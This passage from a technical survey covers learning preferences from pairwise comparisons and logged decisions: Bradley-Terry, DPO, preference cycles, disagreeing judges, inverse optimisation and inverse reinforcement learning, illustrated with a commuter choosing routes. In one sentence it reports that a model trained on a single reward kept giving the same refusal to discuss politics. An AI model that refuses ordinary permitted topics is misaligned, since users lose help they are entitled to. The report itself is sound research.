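The routes show that the substitution works. Suppose a navigation app recommends A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are −3.0, −2.4 and −2.7. At τ = 0.3, the formula for π* changes the recommendations to 16.5% A, 61.0% B and 22.5% C. Someone who saw only the old and new percentages could work backwards:

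0.3 × [log(0.610/0.25) − log(0.165/0.5)] = 0.6,

which is the difference between the scores of B and A.

DPO is simpler and more stable to run, according to Liu and colleagues. But its formula contains only ratios, so the loss stays the same if the probabilities of the winner and the loser both fall by half, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that this can make a model more likely to give answers that never won a comparison.

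### What the judge has to be like

The judge needs no skill at the task, but she has to see and understand both outcomes. Suppose an app asks a driver to choose between two routes and shows only the minutes and euros for each. If route B includes a frightening merge that the screen leaves out, she is comparing the two descriptions rather than the routes themselves. When the options are long written answers, the judge may be able to see all the text and still not take it all in.

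*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models judges who attend to some qualities more than others and fall back on habits for the rest, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. A consistent habit fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the reward model learns the habit too, and ranks a pair the wrong way round whenever the habit outweighs the differences that the judge noticed. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the scores measure quality. The paper argues that a more sophisticated reward model would not help, because without further restrictions many combinations of reward, attention and habit explain the same choices equally well.

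The model also requires log-odds to add up, since they are differences between scores. If the log-odds of B over C are 0.3 and those of C over A are 0.3, those of B over A must be 0.6. Suppose instead that the app asks the driver about each pair 100 times. She picks B over A 65 times, B over C 57 times and C over A 90 times, perhaps because cutting a trip from 30 minutes to 15 is such an obvious gain. Her choices give a consistent ranking of B, then C, then A. But when each pair comes up equally often, fitted Bradley-Terry scores always rank the options by total wins. C has 133 wins and B has 122, so the fitted scores put C first.

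*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits any set of log-odds into a part that one scale can represent and a cyclic part that it can't. A cyclic part makes intransitive preferences likely, but they appear only when it dominates the other part. The driver's log-odds have a cyclic part, but the driver's preferences are still transitive.

### Cycles

Someone with truly cyclic preferences would pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can reproduce any preferences without cycles, provided that they only have to match the direction of each preference and not its exact probability.

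A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do, a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three drivers rank the routes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Drivers who differ only in λ could never produce this cycle, because the majority would always agree with the driver whose λ is in the middle. No λ fits the third driver's ranking, since preferring C to A requires a λ below 1.25 and preferring A to B requires one above 2.5. She must have some other reason, such as a dislike of the interchange where B leaves the toll road. A cycle requires disagreement on more than one dimension, and people who judge written answers can disagree about accuracy, tone, length and much else.

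It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also proves that with at least three judges, and under its assumptions about how their rankings vary, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But one cycle among thousands of answers may not matter much. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) compared 20 answers to each prompt and found cycles for 57% of prompts. Their "annotators" were five reward models, one for each quality that people had rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset, such as helpfulness and verbosity. These models agreed with the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of held-out pairs. The 57% figure shows that different standards of quality conflict, as do noisy models of them, but it doesn't measure how often human judges produce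 cycles.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often language models violated transitivity when judging long answers: 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's cycles may come from switching between several orderings, each of which is consistent.

Some researchers think that preference cycles are mostly noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing them improved results in choosing answers, ranking models and instruction tuning. This is limited evidence that cycles are noise, because choosing the best answer and ranking models both require an order, so removing cycles would help with those tasks even if the cycles were real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often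 intransitive, but keeps Bradley-Terry as an approximation and corrects or down-weights the labels that form cycles. Its mix of human and machine labelling reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone.

### Models without a single scale

The alternative is to give up the idea that every answer has one score. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each answer a list of numbers instead. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds of y over y′ are

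s(y, y′) = v₁v′₂ − v₂v′₁,

which changes sign when the answers swap places, as it should. If the second number is always 1, this is just v₁ − v′₁, the Bradley-Terry model. But if A, B and C sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, then s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) are all about 0.87, so each beats the next about 70% of the time.

The model's designers tested it on cycles they created by switching the standard of quality from one pair to the next. This shows that the model can represent a cycle if there is one.

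Without a single scale, "the best answer" no longer has an obvious meaning. Pásztor and colleagues compare three ways to choose when the drivers' rankings form a cycle:

- RLHF fits scores anyway, and the result depends on which pairs the developer happened to include. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, A comes first. If they leave out A against B, B does.
- Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice as a game between two models, each trying to give the answer that more people prefer. With three equal groups, the solution is to recommend each route a third of the time.
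- Their own method has the models move in turn, as in the economist Stackelberg's theory of competition. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to beat it. If the Leader says A, the Follower says C, then A's other rival B in reply to C, and so on round the cycle.

Taking turns helps when a driver can ask for another suggestion. After three attempts, the chance that she has seen her favourite route is 100% with the Follower, compared with 70% with random recommendations.

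Pásztor and colleagues then trained small language models with each method, using their five-quality preference model as the judge. The Leader's answers beat the original model's 73% of the time and tied with the Nash method's. The Follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time and beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time. The model trained on a single reward did worst, and when sampled repeatedly, it kept giving the same refusal to discuss politics. Its answers did well on brevity and simplicity but were less helpful.

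These results show how well each method optimises a particular preference model. A larger experiment used separate benchmarks, with mixed results. On AlpacaEval, which approximates human judgements, the Follower scored 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model with the same starting point. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, compared with 75.2% for the DPO model. The method also requires a second answer to every prompt, and the quality of the preference model limits its performance.

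### Near-ties

If λ is 2.5, the driver doesn't care whether she takes A or B, and each option wins about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this by giving A and B equal scores, which makes the probability that either wins exactly 0.5. Nath and colleagues say that an ideal model would assign equal scores, so their claim that Bradley-Terry models cannot perfectly capture such pairs is wrong if taken literally.

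Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a tie looks the same as a clear win. Nath and colleagues found that the two answers had equal ratings in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset that language models helped to label. They also point out that if two answers are tied but one of them rarely appears in other comparisons, its score may be far from correct. Collecting more labels would fix both problems but would cost more.

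An easier remedy is to let the judge say she has no preference. The basic Bradley-Terry formula can't represent that reply because its two probabilities add up to 1. *TODO* (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation) adds a third outcome to the formula and uses the extended version to train language models.

### Judges who differ

A forced choice hides more than ties. Suppose the app asks 1,000 drivers to choose between A and B, and each route gets 500 votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers like these cannot show why the votes are split. Three possible explanations make very different predictions about what would happen if the app asked more:

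| Why the vote is split | Drivers who change their answer when asked again | Drivers who say "no preference" if allowed to |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver answers at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 0% | 0% |
| All find the routes equal, and the app makes them choose | 50% | 100% |

The developer should also respond differently to each situation, by averaging random answers, giving different drivers different recommendations when their disagreement is lasting, and asking a further question or none when there is a tie. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeat questions measure lasting disagreement and a "no preference" button measures ties, and that the developer needs both to tell all three situations apart. They assume that a judge's second answer is independent of her first, given her stable tastes. But people who remember their first answer may repeat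 it to be consistent, which would look like a stable taste. The only tests so far use simulated data.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people to choose among three options instead of two. To prove that two are not enough, they suppose that half the population has preference weights w and the other half has the exact opposite, −w. Whatever pair the developer shows, the two halves cancel out and each option gets 50% of the votes. If each person answers only once, even answers from infinitely many people won't reveal that there are two groups.

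Choices among three options can distinguish divided judges from indifferent ones even when pairwise choices can't. Suppose half the judges like long answers and half like short ones, with weights of 2 and −2 on a length scale where a short answer counts as −1, a medium one as 0 and a long one as 1. The judges split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if they had no preferences. But when they choose among all three, 44% pick the short answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one. Judges with no preferences would pick each a third of the time.

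Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that three-way choices can reveal the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough, and that the options shown to a person don't depend on her tastes. The proof about pairs depends on there being people with exactly opposite weights. That is plausible when some people prefer talkative answers and others prefer terse ones, but it can't happen among drivers who all dislike both delays and tolls.

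Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairs are sufficient if each person compares enough varied ones and the developer knows which answers came from whom, so their paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, slightly overstates the result. However, the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of weights, so a large reward model would need a great many. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a related problem, finding that pairwise comparisons cannot identify how people's rewards for different options vary together, but that asking people to choose the best of three can.

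Chidambaram and colleagues use the answers by alternating between estimating each person's type and training a separate language model for each type. They tested this on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Models trained on plentiful data with the types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so most of the gap remained. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%.

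Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward, which can differ from what would be best on average. Suppose three drivers have β = 0.5. For the first, B is 10 minutes better than A, and for the other two it is 4 minutes worse. The first picks B 99% of the time and the others 12% of the time, so B gets only 41% of the votes, although choosing B for everyone would save 2 minutes in total. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference counts for hardly more than a fairly strong one. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that pooling gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and it proposes a different way of combining the answers.

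*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when users' preferences differ, DPO in effect ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. It also confirms earlier findings that no method can learn the average reward across users from anonymous comparisons. Learning it requires some information about who gave which answer, which many preference datasets don't record.

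## How are preferences recovered from decisions that solve an optimisation problem?

An ordinary decision compares the chosen option with each alternative, without anyone having to ask for the comparison. When the driver takes B with all three roads open, the observer learns two comparisons, B over A and B over C, whereas her tap in the app gave only the first. A choice among n options gives n − 1 comparisons, provided that the observer knows what the options were.

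Inverse optimisation starts by writing down the forward problem that the person is assumed to solve:

minimise f(x, θ) over all x in X.

Here x is a decision, X is the set of decisions open to her, and θ contains the unknown preference weights. The inverse-feasible set of an observed decision x̂ is every θ under which x̂ is optimal:

Θ(x̂) = {θ : f(x̂, θ) ≤ f(x, θ) for every x in X}.

For the driver's trip on B, this set is the range of λ from 0.625 to 2.5, which the same two comparisons gave earlier. If the observer sees several decisions and expects them all to be optimal, the set shrinks to the weights that make every decision optimal.

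The definition requires one inequality per alternative. This is manageable for three routes, but a journey with 30 forks in a row and two choices at each has more than a billion routes.

### From one linear program to another

Ahuja and Orlin avoided the list by using duality, the fact that every linear program comes with a second one that bounds its answer. Chan and colleagues set out the argument for a forward problem of the form

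minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b,

where the constraints A and b are known and the costs c are not. It goes as follows.

1. Attach a price yᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint, choosing the prices so that Aᵀy = c.
2. Every allowed decision x then satisfies c·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b, so no decision can cost less than b·y.
3. If the observed decision x̂ costs exactly b·y, it must be optimal. The converse also holds: if x̂ is optimal, some set of prices brings this lower bound up to its cost.
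4. The gap between the two, c·x̂ − b·y, equals y·(Ax̂ − b). This is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so it is zero only if every term is. A constraint that x̂ satisfies with room to spare must have a price of zero, a condition called complementary slackness.

The inverse-feasible set is therefore every c for which there are prices y with

Aᵀy = c, y ≥ 0, and yᵢ = 0 wherever x̂ leaves room.

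The forward problem is to find the decision given the costs. In the inverse problem, the decision is known and the unknowns c and y never multiply each other, so all the conditions are linear.

To apply this to the routes, let x_A, x_B and x_C be 1 for the route the driver takes and 0 for the others. They must add up to 1 and cannot be negative. Call the price on the first requirement v (it can have either sign, because the requirement is an equation), and the prices on the other three s_A, s_B and s_C. Step 1 becomes

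v + s_A = 30, v + s_B = 20 + 4λ, v + s_C = 15 + 12λ.

She took B, so x_B is 1. This is above its minimum of 0, so s_B must be zero, and v, the cost of her trip, equals 20 + 4λ. Then s_A = 10 − 4λ and s_C = 8λ − 5, which are the number of minutes by which routes A and C are worse than B. Neither can be negative, so λ lies between 0.625 and 2.5.

The benefit is larger on a network. There, each junction has one price, which is the cost of the best route from it to work, and each stretch of road adds one inequality. For the road with 30 forks, 31 prices and 60 inequalities replace a billion comparisons.

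Many weights usually remain, and the classical tie-break is to choose those closest to a prior guess ĉ. Minimising the sum of |cⱼ − ĉⱼ| keeps the problem linear, because each absolute value can be replaced by a new variable at least as large as both cⱼ − ĉⱼ and ĉⱼ − cⱼ. If a transport planner guesses that λ is 3 before seeing the driver take B, the method changes it to 2.5. This value only just explains her trip, because it makes A and B equally good.

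### The zero answer

If the observer leaves both weights free, setting both to zero satisfies every condition, as R = 0 did in inverse reinforcement learning. The observer must therefore exclude this answer, for example by requiring the weights to add to 1 or, as in the route example, by fixing one of them.

Zero weights may even be the only solution. The driver's 20 logged trips (15 on B, 4 on C and 1 on A) can all be optimal only if the three routes have the same weighted sum of minutes and euros, which happens only when both weights are zero. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that classical methods return trivial solutions like this when their assumption that decisions are optimal fails. Excluding zero leaves the inverse-feasible set empty for such data, so the observer at least learns that something is wrong.

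### Decisions that no weights explain

With real logs, the observer has to minimise a measure of misfit instead of requiring an exact fit. The most widely applicable measure is the suboptimality loss, which is the cost of the observed decision minus the cost of the best available one, both computed from the estimated weights. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) named this loss, although Troutt and colleagues had minimised the same quantity about a decade earlier.

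Another measure is the distance between the observed decision and the nearest decision that would be optimal under the estimated weights. With three separate routes, this means counting the trips where the chosen route is not optimal under those weights. The table gives both measures for the 20 trips.

| λ | Suboptimality loss (total minutes) | Trips left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 16 |
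| 0.625 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 0.63 | 7.64 | 5 |
| 1 | 18 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 114 | 19 |

The suboptimality loss and the number of unexplained trips are both lowest at λ = 0.625, where routes B and C tie, so trips on either count as optimal and only the trip on A is unexplained. When λ rises to 0.63, route C becomes 0.04 minutes worse than B. The suboptimality loss hardly changes, but the number of unexplained trips jumps from 1 to 5 and stays there until λ reaches 2.5, so an algorithm trying to minimise that number has no slope to follow.

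This is why the distance loss is hard to use. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that minimising it is NP-hard even when the person's problem is easy, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The suboptimality loss is convex when the cost is linear in the weights, so any local minimum is a global one. If the person's problem is a linear program, minimising this loss is a linear program too. The observer keeps the prices from the derivation above but minimises the total gap between c·x̂ and b·y instead of requiring it to be zero.

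In return, the distance loss offers consistency. According to Chan and colleagues, Aswani and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with enough data, minimising this loss gives predictions as close to people's decisions as any weights in the model allow. Recovering the true weights requires further conditions, such as a strictly convex forward objective, under which the best decision is always unique and shifts as the weights change. The driver's cost is linear, so it isn't strictly convex.

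Neither guarantee holds for the suboptimality loss. For example, a driver whose λ is 1 and who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes with β = 0.2 takes B on 54% of mornings, C on 30% and A on 16%. Her average loss is lowest at λ = 0.625, and observing more trips would not change that. The loss penalises each mistake in proportion to the minutes it wastes. Lowering λ to 0.625 reduces the loss on her many trips on C to zero, while somewhat increasing the loss on her fewer trips on A.

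A third family of losses measures how far the observed decision is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. For smooth problems these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the system of prices to curved objectives and constraints. In 2011, Keshavarz and colleagues proposed fixing the decision, choosing the prices that come closest to satisfying the conditions, and minimising the remaining violation. If only the objective is unknown, this is usually a convex problem. In the routes example, if the three price equations must hold exactly, the remaining violation is the suboptimality loss, with the same error. In general, it combines violations of different conditions, and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider it harder to interpret than wasted minutes or a distance.

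They also relate the losses mathematically. If the forward objective curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, then

suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × squared distance to the predicted decision.

A person whose decision has nearly the lowest cost must then have chosen nearly what the model predicts. For a linear cost, γ is zero, and the inequality doesn't limit how far the decision can be from the prediction. For example, at λ = 0.63, the costs of routes B and C differ by only 0.04 minutes, but the routes follow different roads.

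Decisions that come in whole units, such as which patients to admit or which trucks to send, are the hardest case for methods based on prices. Integer programs have a form of duality, but it can require exponentially many prices. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows that the suboptimality loss avoids this problem. For any set of options, the value of the best option is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, so the loss is still convex. To find which way to adjust the weights, the observer needs only a program that solves the forward problem for a given guess. For an exact fit, a cutting-plane method uses the same program. It solves the forward problem with the current weights, adds the requirement that the observed decision be at least as good as that solution, finds new weights, and repeats until no option beats the observed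 decision.

Observers can also allow for people who accept any option within a known margin of the best, using a bounded-rationality loss defined by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues. With a margin of 6 minutes, all 20 of the driver's trips fit when λ is between 1 and 1.375. That interval excludes 0.625, so the estimate depends heavily on the margin, which someone has to choose.

Their main proposal reduces overfitting by having the observer minimise the worst loss over all data distributions within some distance of the recorded one, rather than the loss on the recorded decisions alone. When the cost function is linear, this too can be a convex problem, and in their tests it often predicted new decisions better than earlier methods. They designed it for noisy records, people who settle for less than the best option, and cases where the person's true objective is not among the candidates.

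### Learning from a stream of decisions

A navigation service doesn't have to wait for a complete log. In the online version of the problem, which Bärmann and colleagues introduced, the learner sees the morning's roads and tolls, recommends the best route under its current weights, sees which route the driver takes, and updates the weights. Applied to λ, one of their algorithms follows the slope of the suboptimality loss:

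new λ = old λ − η × (toll she paid − toll on the recommended route).

If the driver pays more than the app predicted, the app lowers its estimate of how much she minds paying. The table shows six mornings for a driver whose λ is 1, with η fixed at 0.2. Route C is discounted on three of those mornings.

| Morning | Toll on C (euros) | Estimate | Recommended | Taken | Minutes lost by the recommendation |
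|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.0 | A | B | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.2 | B | B | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | B | C | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 | B | C | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.6 | C | C | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.6 | C | B | 3 |

The last column is the cost of following the recommendation minus the cost of her own choice, both calculated with her true λ. Its running total, 11 minutes so far, is the regret. The app can't compute the regret because it has only an estimate of λ. It changes that estimate only when its recommendation is wrong, so on the second morning it keeps an estimate of 2.2, which is incorrect but gives the right recommendation. The update after the sixth morning would raise the estimate back to 2.2, which is why the actual algorithm takes smaller steps over time.

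For n non-negative weights that add up to 1, Bärmann and colleagues prove that another of their algorithms has an average regret after T decisions of at most

2K √(ln n / T),

where K is the largest difference between two options on any feature. With two features, a K of 15 and 1,000 trips, the bound is about 0.8 on this scale, or 1.6 minutes per trip for a driver with λ = 1. Halving it takes four times as many trips. The guarantee concerns the quality of the recommendations and not the weights. If no road in the city charged a toll, the app could give perfect advice forever without learning anything about λ. Bärmann and colleagues therefore argue that it would be too ambitious to ask the estimates to converge to the truth.

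Under that bound on the average, the total regret may keep growing in proportion to √T. Later algorithms reduced the growth to d log T, where d is the number of weights. A finite total was possible, but only with a bound that grew exponentially in d. In early 2026, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* still described a finite and practically useful bound as an important open problem.

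Researchers solved it within months. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose total regret is at most proportional to d, however long the stream lasts. Dewasurendra had just reached the same order with a method far too slow to run. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the order to √d on average, but its randomised algorithm has no guarantee of a practical running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved √d without randomness and in polynomial time. If the weights and the options' features are vectors of length at most 1, its total regret stays below 13√d. With 100 weights, that means below 130 over any number of decisions, where a single mistake adds at most 2 to the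 regret.

No learner can guarantee a total loss of lower order than √d. Suppose that each of the d weights is set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, and that in each of d rounds the person chooses between plus one and minus one unit of a new feature. The learner can't infer the new feature's weight from earlier rounds, so on average it guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the loss. The expected total loss is therefore d × ½ × 2/√d = √d.

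The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues keeps a record of the directions in which it has learned something about the weights. It takes long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in the others. Cai and colleagues' algorithm does this too, but it never deletes entries from its record, so it has to be cautious. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm deletes an entry once the estimate has moved far from its value when the entry was made.

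These bounds allow the options to change in any way from one round to the next, even if an opponent chooses them to mislead the learner. They do require a linear objective and weights that never change. Optimal choices matter less than one might expect. Gupta and colleagues need each choice to be only at least as good, by the person's own weights, as what the learner recommended. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, drops even that. He compares the recommendations with what the person actually did and bounds the difference by a constant times

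√d + d^(1/4) √D,

where D is the total amount by which the person's own choices fell short of the best available. If the driver wastes two minutes every morning, D grows in proportion to the number of mornings, but its square root grows more slowly, so the average regret per trip still goes to zero. By her own standards, the app ends up doing at least about as well as she does. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for apprenticeship learning has the same character.

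### How many decisions are enough?

Regret bounds cover a learner that keeps receiving corrections. An analyst with a fixed log wants to know how often the estimated weights will fail on a decision outside it. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, answer this for people who always choose optimally. Suppose that the analyst has T decisions, drawn independently from the same distribution of circumstances, and picks weights that explain all of them by minimising a suitable convex function. With probability at least 1 − β (here β is a risk of failure, not the driver's consistency), the share of new decisions that the weights fail to explain is at most

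(2/T)(d + log(1/β)),

provided that T is more than 2(d + log(1/β)). With 10 weights, 1,000 decisions and 95% confidence, this comes to 2.6%.

Each decision rules out part of the space of possible weights, but at most d of the decisions determine the estimate, just as two lines are enough to fix a corner in the plane. A new decision contradicts the estimate only if it would be one of those few. Since the decisions are interchangeable, the chance of that is at most about d/T.

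An estimate counts as explaining a decision even if that decision only ties for best. The planner who started from a guess of 3 and stopped at 2.5 has explained the trip on B but cannot predict whether the driver will take A or B tomorrow. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend the incenter, an estimate that stays away from every tie. It requires each chosen option to beat each alternative by a margin proportional to how much their features differ. For the single trip on B, it gives a λ of about 1.2. With this estimate, the bound applies to predicting the exact decision, as long as the inverse-feasible set has an interior. The set always has one when there are finitely many options and the best one is always unique.

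Fatemi and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the order d/T in the worst case, and their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights show errors falling at that rate. The condition in their title matters most in practice. A single absent-minded trip can leave no weights that explain every decision, and the theorem then doesn't apply. They leave noisy decisions to future work. Older bounds do cover noisy decisions, but the gap between the average suboptimality loss on logged decisions and the loss on new ones then shrinks only as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times the data instead of twice.

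One of their conclusions is now out of date. They show that, for a class of estimators that always choose a corner of the inverse-feasible set, total regret can grow as d log T even when circumstances arise at random. This matched the best guarantees in their comparison for circumstances chosen by an opponent, so they concluded that randomness makes the problem no easier for such estimators. The √d algorithms now achieve much lower regret when an opponent chooses the circumstances than these estimators do when the circumstances are random. The d log T growth is therefore due to the estimators, not the data.

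### What "unlabelled" means

Lin and colleagues call decision logs unlabelled because nobody has recorded a preference, a score or a reason. Fatemi and colleagues, by contrast, describe inverse optimisation as supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, with the circumstances as the input and the decision as the label. Under either description, the log has no label for the preferences the observer wants to learn.

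Bärmann and colleagues assume that the observer has full information about the options on every occasion, and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues assume that the observer knows the constraints on the person's actions. The driver's 20 trips show why this information matters. So far the observer has assumed the same times and tolls every day, and no value of λ fit all 20 trips. Suppose the observer now looks up the tolls and finds that they were three times as high on the morning she took A, and that C cost only 8 euros on the four mornings she took it. Choosing A when B cost 12 euros means that 30 ≤ 20 + 12λ, so λ is at least 0.83. Choosing C at 8 euros means that 15 + 8λ ≤ 20 + 4λ, so λ is at most 1.25. All 20 trips are now consistent with a λ between 0.83 and 1.25. The trips on B alone gave a range of 0.625–2.5, so the trips that looked like mistakes have narrowed it.

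The modeller also chooses the form of the objective, because decisions can't determine it. Any increasing transformation of the objective fits them equally well, as with Afriat's utility functions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues observe that the data can show at most which options the driver would pick in each situation. Some methods build a flexible objective from similarities to past decisions instead of a fixed list of features, but the result is harder to interpret and can overfit.

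Sometimes it isn't clear whether a habit reflects a preference. A driver who never uses the toll road may have a high λ, which is a weight, or her car may lack the electronic tag that opens the gate, which is a constraint. Most methods that Chan and colleagues survey estimate one and assume the other is known. In special cases an observer can estimate both together, but the problem becomes much harder to solve, and a log in which she never takes the toll road is fully consistent with both explanations.

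Unlabelled data therefore save work only for the people whose decisions were logged. Somebody still has to reconstruct what each of them could have done and decide which features might have mattered. In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to answer a question, but the app records both options automatically.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a special case

The forward problem can also be a Markov decision process. An ordinary MDP is equivalent to a linear program whose unknowns are the values V(s) of the states:

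minimise Σ V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where the sum inside the constraint runs over the possible next states. The constraints say that being in a state is worth at least as much as any action available there, and minimising pushes each value down until the best action meets its constraint exactly.

Suppose an observer knows the person's policy but not R. By complementary slackness, the policy is optimal if and only if the constraint holds with equality for the action she takes in each state. The inverse-feasible set is therefore every R for which some values V satisfy all the inequalities, with equality for her actions. These conditions are linear because they contain no products of R and V. Chan and colleagues credit this formulation to Erkin and colleagues in 2010. Solving the equations for V and substituting the result into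 the inequalities gives Ng and Russell's conditions for IRL. In the driver example, the values of the two junctions are the negatives of the junction prices from the network version.

IRL with an exactly optimal demonstrator is thus one case of inverse optimisation. The probabilistic versions are close relatives. The maximum-entropy method minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of her route. Divided by β, that is

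cost of her route + (1/β) log Σ exp(−β × cost),

with the sum over all routes. As β grows, the second term approaches minus the cost of the best route, and the whole expression becomes the suboptimality loss. The common loss in inverse optimisation is therefore what remains of the common loss in IRL when the observer assumes that mistakes almost never happen. On the 20 trips with unchanging tolls, the maximum-entropy estimate of λ is 0.97 with β fixed at 0.5, 0.72 at β = 2 and 0.64 at β = 10, on its way to 0.625. This also explains why the suboptimality loss misjudges a driver who makes frequent mistakes.

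So Lin and colleagues' first distinction, between solutions to an optimisation model and sequences of states and actions, describes what researchers in each field usually do, not two kinds of inference. In inverse optimisation, the forward problem is typically a single decision with explicit constraints, such as a budget, a capacity or a requirement to use a whole number of trucks. The data are many such decisions under different constraints, and researchers usually assume that each is optimal or nearly so. In IRL, the forward problem unfolds over time and its outcomes may be uncertain. The data are often trajectories through one environment, and researchers usually assume that choices are Boltzmann-rational.

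Chan and colleagues note that the two literatures grew up in parallel with little exchange. This probably explains their different habits better than any mathematical obstacle does, since an analyst can fit the Boltzmann formula to a log of single decisions or compute the suboptimality loss of a trajectory. Problem size is a more practical reason to keep both sets of tools. The linear program above needs a constraint for every action in every state, which is impossible for a language model or a robot with a camera. IRL researchers use approximate methods for such problems, and Chan and colleagues describe inverse optimisation for approximately solved forward problems as unexplored.

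## What if the people observed are not experts and disagree?

The 20 logged trips came from one driver. Suppose an observer instead sees two drivers on the same morning: Clara takes route C and Anna takes route A. Clara's choice is optimal only if λ is at most 0.625, and Anna's only if λ is at least 2.5, so no single value explains both. An observer who wants one number anyway can add up the suboptimality losses of the two trips, which come to

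- 15 − 12λ when λ is below 0.625,
- 5 + 4λ when λ is between 0.625 and 2.5,
- 12λ − 15 when λ is above 2.5.

The total is lowest, at 7.5 minutes, when λ = 0.625. This value describes neither driver well. It makes routes B and C tie, so it only just explains Clara's choice, and it makes Anna appear to waste 7.5 minutes.

The estimate also depends on the units. The losses above are in minutes because the example fixes the weight on minutes at 1. Dividing them by λ converts them to euros, and the total becomes 12 euros at λ = 0.625 and 6 euros at λ = 2.5, so the minimum is now at 2.5. Scaling the two weights so that their vector has length 1 also moves the estimate to 2.5. At that value, A and B tie, and Clara appears to waste 15 minutes. If some λ explained every trip, its loss would be zero in any units and the scaling wouldn't matter. When people disagree, the scaling can determine whose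 choice the estimate explains.

### One truth, many perceptions

Lin and colleagues assume that people disagree because they perceive the same facts differently. Their model has one true set of weights, θ*, which none of the people observed knows. Each person has a noisy perception of θ*, called θ̂, and makes the decision that is optimal given θ̂. For rideshare drivers, θ* might be the travel time on each road, and θ̂ a driver's impression of those times. The platform sees people's decisions and circumstances, but neither θ* nor anyone's θ̂.

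Suppose the two drivers work for a delivery firm, and an hour of a driver and her van is worth 60 euros to the firm. The true λ in this model is then 1. Clara thinks an hour is worth 120 euros, so she acts as if λ were 0.5. Anna thinks it is worth 20 euros, so she acts as if λ were 3.

Lin and colleagues judge a recommendation by two averages. The *actual optimality gap* is how much worse the recommendation is than the best option, according to the true weights:

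E[f(θ*, recommendation) − f(θ*, best option under θ*)].

The *perceived optimality gap* is how much worse the recommendation looks to the person who receives it than the option she would have chosen herself:

E[f(θ̂, recommendation) − f(θ̂, her own choice)].

The perceived gap matters because drivers may ignore good advice if it looks bad to them. The table gives both gaps in minutes.

| Recommendation | Actual gap | Perceived by Clara | Perceived by Anna | Average perceived gap |
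|---|---|---|---|---|
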